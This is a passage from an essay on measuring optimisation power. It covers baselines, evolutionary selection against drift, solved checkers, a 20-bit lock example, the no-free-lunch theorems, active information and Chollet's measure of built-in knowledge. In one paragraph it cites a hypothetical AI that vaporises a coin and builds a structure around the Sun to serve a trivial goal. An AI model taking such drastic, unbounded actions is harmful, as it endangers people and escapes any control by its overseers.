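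The single-draw baseline covers only the last step. If a chess grandmaster thinks of eight promising moves and plays the best, the 3.92 bits measure her choice among the eight, but not whatever made them all promising. To include that, we need another baseline, such as the moves a beginner would think of, and then another for the beginner. We also can't add up the scores for each stage. Picking the best of eight winners, each of them the best of eight draws, is the same as picking the best of 64. Its expected optimisation power is 6.84 bits against a single draw, but the two stages score 3.92 bits each against their own baselines, which adds up to 7.84. With KL divergence, the sum is too low instead, at 3.48 bits rather than 4.58.

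### Selection against drift

Biologists have a baseline of this kind for natural selection. Even if no gene affected survival, a population's genes would change over the generations through mutation and neutral drift, which occurs because some individuals have more offspring by luck. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measured what selection adds as the KL divergence D(*p* ‖ *q*), where *p* is the distribution of outcomes with selection and *q* the distribution without it. An outcome can be a genotype, a visible trait or the make-up of the whole population. If selection fixes the nucleotide at *n* places in a stretch of DNA and leaves the rest to chance, the result is 2*n* bits, since each place could have held any of four nucleotides.

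Their simplest example starts with one copy of a beneficial gene in a population of *N*. Under drift alone, the chance that its descendants eventually take over is 1/*N*. In a population of 100, if selection makes the takeover certain, both the information and the optimisation power are log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If selection only raises the chance to 20%, we get

0.2 × log₂ (0.2 ÷ 0.01) + 0.8 × log₂ (0.8 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.62 bits

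Yudkowsky's measure averages 0.2 × 6.6, or 1.3 bits, in this case.

They also simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 places in the genome, each holding either a beneficial or a harmful variant. Selection was weak, contributing only about 0.088 bits at each place. By our calculation, that means the beneficial variant was present about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Across the whole genome, the total was 88 bits.

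A great advantage of the neutral baseline is that we can sometimes measure it instead of working it out from theory. The distribution of a trait under neutrality is roughly its distribution among random DNA sequences, and for some traits researchers can make such sequences and measure the trait in them. Hledík and colleagues cite experiments in yeast and *E. coli* that measured how strongly random stretches of DNA switch a gene on. This is the same controlled experiment as in the tidying robot example, with random DNA in place of the room without a robot.

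Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, object that the baseline depends on mutation rates. Suppose a gene has two versions, and mutations away from the favoured version are 999 times as common as mutations towards it. Without selection, the favoured version would eventually have a probability of one in a thousand, so if selection makes it universal, the measure gives about 10 bits. Peck and Waxman say this should be impossible, because a choice between two alternatives can't convey more than one bit. They add that a change in radiation could alter the mutation rates and therefore the score, even if mutations were always too rare to affect how selection proceeds.

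The first part of this objection seems right about information but doesn't carry over to optimisation. Peck and Waxman want to know how much we can learn about an organism's environment from its genes, and the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit. Optimisation power has no such limit, since the tidying robot scored 11 bits in a room with only two states.

Even if we know everything about the genes, the score depends on how long we choose to run the neutral population, which evolves without selection. Suppose that mutation is equally common in both directions, at one in a hundred million per generation, and that the population starts with the favoured version everywhere. Without selection, it would almost certainly still have that version after a million generations, so keeping it scores only 0.014 bits. The score rises to 0.82 bits after a hundred million generations and approaches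 1 bit if we wait indefinitely, although selection removes the harmful mutations in the same way throughout.

We also have to decide whether to include mutation in the baseline. *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) notes that if we include it, the divergence measures how far selection concentrates populations around states of high fitness. If we leave it out, some of the divergence will reflect mutation.

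Peck and Waxman prefer to compare the number of possible types of organism with the number that are at least as fit as the one we observe. This is in effect Yudkowsky's measure with a uniform baseline, and it avoids mutation rates. But for a continuous trait it depends on the units. In their example, a male's mating call can be anywhere from 0 to 120 decibels, and his is 19.9 decibels. Calls between 19.9 and about 20.1 decibels are at least as good, so his call scores log₂ (120 ÷ 0.2), or 9.2 bits. If we measure it in watts per square metre instead, the same call scores 37.7 bits.

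One proposal is that the biology may determine the right scale. The loudness of a male's call depends on causes such as his genes and how much food is nearby, but it still varies somewhat when these are fixed. For almost any such trait, there is a scale on which the remaining uncertainty is the same whatever values the causes take. If everyone used this scale, the choice between decibels and watts would no longer matter. Researchers have proved this only for single traits, not for several at once, and we would still have to choose which causes to include. But this is one of the few proposals in which the system, rather than the observer, would determine the scale.

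### Knowing the seed

A computer usually calculates its random draws from a starting number, or seed. Someone who knows the seed of the best-of-eight program can work out all eight options in advance, including the one the program would have produced if it had stopped after one draw. If that first option is the best of the eight, which happens one time in eight, the program scores 0 bits for her. Otherwise, its score is infinite. So this baseline, which looked like part of the program, depends on what the observer knows, as it did with the deck of cards that the observer had looked through.

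She can avoid this by treating the run as one of many that the program might have made with other seeds. Across those runs, a single draw has the original distribution, and the expected optimisation power is again 3.92 bits. Although she knows how this run will turn out, she can still calculate how often single draws do as well. She can do this more easily than most people, since she could run the program with every possible seed and count.

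If the draws came from a truly random source such as radioactive decay, then on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics there would be no seed for anyone to know, and the probability of each option would be a fact about the machine. But a program that uses a seed chooses among its options in exactly the same way, so it would be strange if only the program that uses radioactive decay were optimising.

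The baseline for the seeded program is a frequency in a set of runs, and we have to decide which runs belong in that set. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. The woman with the taco belongs to her street, her state and the world, and tacos have a different frequency in each. Someone who asks a language model an easy question may find that one reply in four is excellent, while only one in a thousand is excellent across all the questions that people ask. An excellent reply then counts as 2 bits of optimisation if we hold the question fixed, or about 10 if we include all questions.

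Sometimes the process itself gives us a reason to prefer one class. The best-of-eight program compares the scores of its options by the same rule whatever the seed is, so it makes sense to vary the seed. Similarly, the sorting program can handle any order of the deck, so it makes sense to vary the order. But this tells us only which cases to include, and we also need to know how often each one occurs. If we give every seed the same weight, the program that generates the draws determines this for the best-of-eight program, but the sorting code doesn't determine how often each deck order occurs.

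The neutral baseline depends on a class too. Hledík and colleagues explain their measure by asking how differently a sequence could have evolved "under identical conditions". They mean that the population size, the mutation rates and the other forces of evolution stay the same while the accidents differ. If every molecule also started out the same, and nothing happened by real chance, every repetition would turn out the same. A biologist who had recorded every accident in a population's history could still use this class, and she would get the same number of bits as a colleague who had recorded none. They might well disagree if her colleague preferred to let the neutral population run for ten times as long, but her records wouldn't help them settle it.

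## Solved problems: whether knowing the answer removes the optimisation

Two people can agree on a baseline, and so on a score, and still disagree about whether a process did any optimising. Suppose a program opens a safe with a combination its author stored in it. The open safe is just as improbable under the baseline as if the program had searched for the combination, so the optimisation power is the same. But the program seems to have done hardly any work. Yudkowsky's measure scores the result, whereas Baker's worry about the programmer who knows where her algorithm will end up is partly about the work done to reach it.

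### Checkers

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many, in which higher points are better. If the highest points are equally rare in both, reaching the top earns the same score in each. But a process that always moves uphill will find the top of the single hill, whereas among many hills it will probably get stuck on a low one. The commenter thought finding the highest of many peaks takes a more powerful optimiser.

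Yudkowsky replied that this was an attempt to measure effort, which depends on who is making it, since a problem that one mind solves with a short program may defeat another. He added that a new program could play provably correct checkers. By this reasoning, he wrote, it was "now clear that playing checkers requires no optimization power". He seems to have meant this as a reason to keep effort out of the measure.

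Another commenter objected that a problem can have a known, deterministic solution and still take optimisation to solve. It would be very odd to call something an optimisation problem only until we know the answer. Someone else asked at what point between flowing water and firing neurons a process stops being simple, since a clever enough mind might find us simple too. A participant later called the checkers program the most powerful possible optimiser for the game from its usual starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient, and thought it didn't matter that the program was deterministic.

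The details of the solution support that last view. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and computers had been working on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

"Solved" can mean three things. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. For example, the first player can always win Hex, but on large boards nobody knows how. A game is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved. Its best players had expected a draw for decades, but they couldn't work out from this how to avoid losing.

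Even after a game is weakly solved, a program may still have to search while playing it. Schaeffer and colleagues could not practically store the result of every position, because that would have taken too much space. Searching from the start without stored results would have meant examining about 10²¹ positions, even on very favourable assumptions. They therefore combined the two methods, storing the results of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and searching forwards from the start until they reached these, which took roughly 10¹⁴ computations. They kept only the top of the search tree, about ten million positions, so if someone follows a line of play beyond that, the program has to search again, which takes about two minutes.

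Yudkowsky's measure does not account for this trade between storage and search. If the baseline is random moves, a draw against a strong opponent was as improbable after 2007 as before. A program that looked up every move would also score the same for a draw as one that searched for every move.

### Effort and impressiveness

A commenter who reread Yudkowsky's post realised they had been confusing power with effort for years. On their account, power is what we see when other minds affect the world and we don't care how they search. Effort is the work the search takes, and it depends heavily on the method.

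Yudkowsky had also separated power from impressiveness, using the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers optimised only once while the machine had to optimise every game. Another commenter asked how to add up repeated performances. Suppose a robot always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of which is best. Solving it once scores 3 bits and solving it twice scores 6, because the two baseline probabilities multiply, but it would be strange to say the robot had become twice as powerful. The commenter suggested using the total to measure the optimisation exerted so far, and the expected score from one run to measure the robot's power. Deep Blue's total would then grow with every game while its power stayed the same. The programmers' earlier work would not reduce either figure.

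A measure of optimisation based on the result can conflict sharply with our sense of difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones and all zeros. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores less, because more than two outputs would be acceptable. If there were a million times as many acceptable songs as constant strings, the song would score only 20 bits less, but there are surely far more than that. Yet writing a good song is much harder than producing ten million identical bits, which takes a few lines of code.

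Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that does it and don't notice the work of inventing the program. A mind that couldn't see the pattern but found it easy to sing music files might disagree. Anyone who had to guess at random, and learned only whether each complete guess was right, would find the song easier.

This is a good defence of the measure, but it makes difficulty sound more subjective than it is. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, a commenter compared subtraction with finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. Suppose each problem has exactly one right answer, a string of 20 binary digits. A random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, so each answer scores 20 bits. Subtraction takes about 20 simple steps, but nobody knows a method for the logical problem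 that stays fast for all formulas as they get longer. If no such method exists, as most computer scientists believe, then the difference in difficulty comes from the problems themselves, regardless of what anyone knows.

A critic in the same discussion complained that the measure gives the maximum score to exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. The reply was that a search scores nothing if somebody destroys the computer before it finishes. So the measure does reflect how long a method takes if we apply it to a particular machine with limited time, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

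An optimiser can also score very low despite enormous effort. One of the 2008 commenters imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It might vaporise the coin, then build a structure around the Sun to power a search for evidence that the coin had survived. It would still score slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

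*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They have the opposite problem, because pressing the first gets a vastly higher score for the same movement of a finger. The commenter's complaint was that the measure depends only on the final state and not on how anyone got there. But we can separate the final state from how it was reached by changing the baseline. If the alternative is pressing a button at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The rest of the improbability comes from whatever made a button that could produce the best world.

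In another 2008 example with the same structure, somebody tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then bring about many things that Einstein couldn't, although he is no cleverer than before.

### A 20-bit key

We can put numbers on this division with a lock that opens to only one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) keys, each a string of 20 binary digits. If the baseline is a single random key, opening the lock is a 20-bit result. The table compares three programs that can open the lock, none of which tries the same key twice.

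| Program | Bits built in | Bits left to find | Average number of tries | Locks of this type it can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every key | 0 | 20 | 524,288.5 | 1,048,576 |
| Has the first 15 digits | 15 | 5 | 16.5 | 32 |
| Has the whole key | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three programs produce the same 20-bit result. When the author supplies 15 digits of the key, the program has 32 keys left to try, which is 5 bits of search, and when the author supplies the whole key, no search is left.

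Suppose an observer finds out what the key is. She can then work out exactly when each program will succeed, but the program that tries every key still has to make as many attempts as before. Even without knowing the key, she could have been certain that this program would succeed, because it tries every key. Her forecast that the lock will open is the same for all three programs, although one makes about half a million times as many attempts as another.

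How much searching a program has to do depends on how much of the key its author puts into it, not on whether she knows the key. If she knows the key but writes a program that tries every key, the program still has to do the whole search. If she copies the key into the program from the manufacturer's files without reading it, there is nothing left to search for, even though she doesn't know the answer.

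A program can also gain information about the key while it runs. When an ordinary lock rejects the first key, the program has ruled out only one possibility in about a million. But if a light comes on beside every correct binary digit, the program can try any key, change the digits that have no light, and open the lock on its second attempt. It gets all 20 bits from one failed attempt, although its author supplied none of them. The length of the search therefore depends on what each attempt reveals as well as on how many bits are left to find.

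The last column of the table lets us tell built-in bits from discovered ones without asking what anybody knows. We change the lock and see whether the program still works. The program with the whole key opens only one lock, while the exhaustive program and the one that uses the lights open them all. The base-2 logarithm of the number of locks a program can open is 20, 5 or 0 for the programs in the table, which equals the number of bits it has to find. This is much like counting the starting states from which a system reaches its target.

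By this test, the sorting program resembles the program that tries every key, because it works on any deck. Its author can't have built in the moves for each deck. Specifying the moves that sort a random deck takes about 225.6 bits, and a 100-character sorting routine contains only 800 bits, too few to list the moves for four typical decks. The program has to get this information from the cards. So its author can be certain that the deck will come out sorted, even though the program still has to compute the moves.

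This counts against the second form of Baker's puzzle, in which writing an optimisation algorithm yourself makes it stop being one. Something close to that is true of the program with the stored key, which doesn't search at all, but the reason is that the program contains the key. It would be just as true for an observer who didn't know where the program came from.

### No free lunch

A single success can't show how much of the answer an author built into a program, because a program that tries keys in an arbitrary order might happen to start with the right one. But every program that tries all the keys without repeats needs an average of 524,288.5 tries across all the locks.

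This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Wolpert and Macready proved for search in general in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They consider algorithms that search a finite set of points and can find a point's value only by evaluating it. An algorithm may use the values found so far to choose the next point, and it never evaluates the same point twice. Averaged over every possible assignment of values to the points, all such algorithms perform equally well, so one that climbs towards high values is no better at finding them than one that climbs down.

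We can check this with three boxes, each of which may contain a prize. We may open two boxes and want to find at least one prize. There are eight possible arrangements, and every way of choosing the two boxes succeeds in six of them, even if the choice of the second depends on what was in the first.

Now suppose that each box has a 90% chance of matching its neighbour. If the left-hand box is empty, the middle one is probably empty too, so we should try the right-hand one. Opening the two end boxes finds a prize 59% of the time, while opening the left-hand and middle boxes finds one only 55% of the time. Someone who knows that neighbours tend to match can therefore write a better program. But if she still writes one that opens the left-hand and middle boxes, her knowledge doesn't improve its chance of finding a prize.

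Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it will face. The choice of algorithm therefore has to reflect the problem's structure. If people know something about a problem but don't incorporate it into the algorithm, they have no formal assurance that the algorithm will be effective.

The theorems therefore show that the author's knowledge matters, but only through the algorithm she writes. They don't vindicate Baker's second form. An algorithm that is well matched to its problems is a better optimiser for them, and it would be perverse to say that the match stops it from being an optimiser.

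Averaging over every possible problem is also a strong assumption. Toussaint's (2024) lecture slides, *No Free Lunch*, describe a case in which every algorithm that avoids repeats sees the same random values. This happens exactly when values at different points are independent and have the same distribution, so that looking at one point reveals nothing about another. Real problems are rarely like this. Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people actually face won't all be equally likely, and *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* argues that it is often easy to verify that a class of problems doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. Toussaint concludes more modestly that "you must assume something", and suggests asking which assumptions we would generally accept about our physical universe.

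### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, tried to measure how much knowledge about a problem goes into a search. Let *p* be the probability that a random search succeeds, and *q* the probability that the actual search succeeds. They define

endogenous information = −log₂ *p*

exogenous information = −log₂ *q*

active information = log₂ (*q* ÷ *p*)

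Endogenous information measures how hard the problem is for a random search, exogenous information measures how hard it still is for the actual search, and active information is the difference. In their example, we get eight tries at a lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9. The chance of opening it at random is 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits. If we know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits, so this knowledge provides 5 bits of active information. With a single try at our 20-bit key, the program that has the first 15 digits has 15 bits of active information and 5 bits of exogenous information. If a search is certain to succeed, its active information equals Yudkowsky's optimisation power with a uniform baseline.

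The idea comes from the debate about intelligent design, the claim that life shows signs of an intelligent designer. Tellgren's *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007) calls William Dembski one of the movement's most influential contributors. Dembski announced the 2009 article as "Pro-ID" in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*. The article argues that the information in a successful search comes from the programmer, and that it is wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks then asked where a successful search gets the assistance it needs. According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert described Dembski's treatment of his own theorems as "written in jello".

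The definitions could still be useful whatever the motive for them, and they seem to be what Baker's second form needs, since they credit the author rather than the algorithm. But high active information doesn't show that an author supplied anything, because Dembski and Marks also count repeated attempts as a source of it. Compared with a single random try, a program that tries 1,024 keys at random has about 10 bits of active information. A program that tries every key has the full 20 bits, and so does the program with the stored key, though only the second was given the answer by its author.

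We can fix this by giving the random search the same number of tries, as Dembski and Marks do in their example with five wheels. The exhaustive program then has no active information. The program that uses the lights still has 19 bits, because it always succeeds within two tries, whereas two random tries succeed with probability 1 in 2¹⁹. The program gets those bits from the lock as it runs, and neither the programmer nor whoever fitted the lights needed to know the key. Active information therefore doesn't distinguish what an author built into a process from what the process learns, although that distinction determines how much work the process has left to do.

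The uniform baseline causes another problem. Dembski and Marks allow other baselines, but they justify this one by the old principle that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no prior knowledge about them. Suppose the factory makes only 1,024 of the possible keys, and a program guesses at random from those. The program has 10 bits of active information against a uniform baseline, but none against a baseline that reflects the keys in use.

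For a programmer who has studied how the factory usually runs, 10 bits may be a fair measure of what she contributed. But if nearby points in some natural landscape tend to have similar values because of ordinary physics, a process that moves uphill will beat a random search even if nobody has given it information about the landscape. The uniform baseline treats this regularity as information that somebody had to supply, but it may just be a feature of the world and so may belong in the baseline. The score shows only that the process suits its surroundings better than it would suit a world in which every possibility was equally likely.

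### What the developer already knew

In a 2019 paper on how to measure intelligence, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and the experience it gets. He also argued that the hardest tests should use situations that are new to both the system and its developer, since a developer who has seen the questions can build in the answers.

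Chollet measures built-in knowledge with Kolmogorov complexity:

share built in = (complexity of the solution − its complexity given the initial system) ÷ complexity of the solution

For a typical 20-bit key, the complexity of the solution is about 20 bits if we ignore the fixed length of the instructions. The program that has the first 15 digits is missing 5 bits, so the share of the solution built into it is (20 − 5) ÷ 20, or 75%. The share is 100% for the program with the whole key and 0% for the program that tries every key.

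The formula and the condition about developers give different results when a developer knows the key but doesn't build it into her program. By the formula, the program starts with no information about the key, but it fails the condition because the lock isn't new to her. The condition is a sensible precaution, because an examiner usually can't tell how much of a developer's knowledge has ended up in the system. But the formula better describes the work the program still has to do.

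Of these proposals, Chollet's comes closest to vindicating Baker's second form, because it discounts an achievement for what the programmer put into the program. However, it discounts the achievement only as evidence of intelligence. The program with the stored key gets no credit for learning, because it learns nothing, but the open lock is still a 20-bit result.

How much of the solution the sorting program finds depends on what we count as the solution. If the task is to sort one particular deck, the solution is a list of moves, and the program finds almost all of them. If the task is to sort decks in general, the solution is a method, and the program's author is right to think that she did all the work of finding it, just as Deep Blue's programmers could regard their work as a one-time effort. But the program still has to find the moves for each new deck, even if she has already looked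 at the cards and worked out the moves herself.
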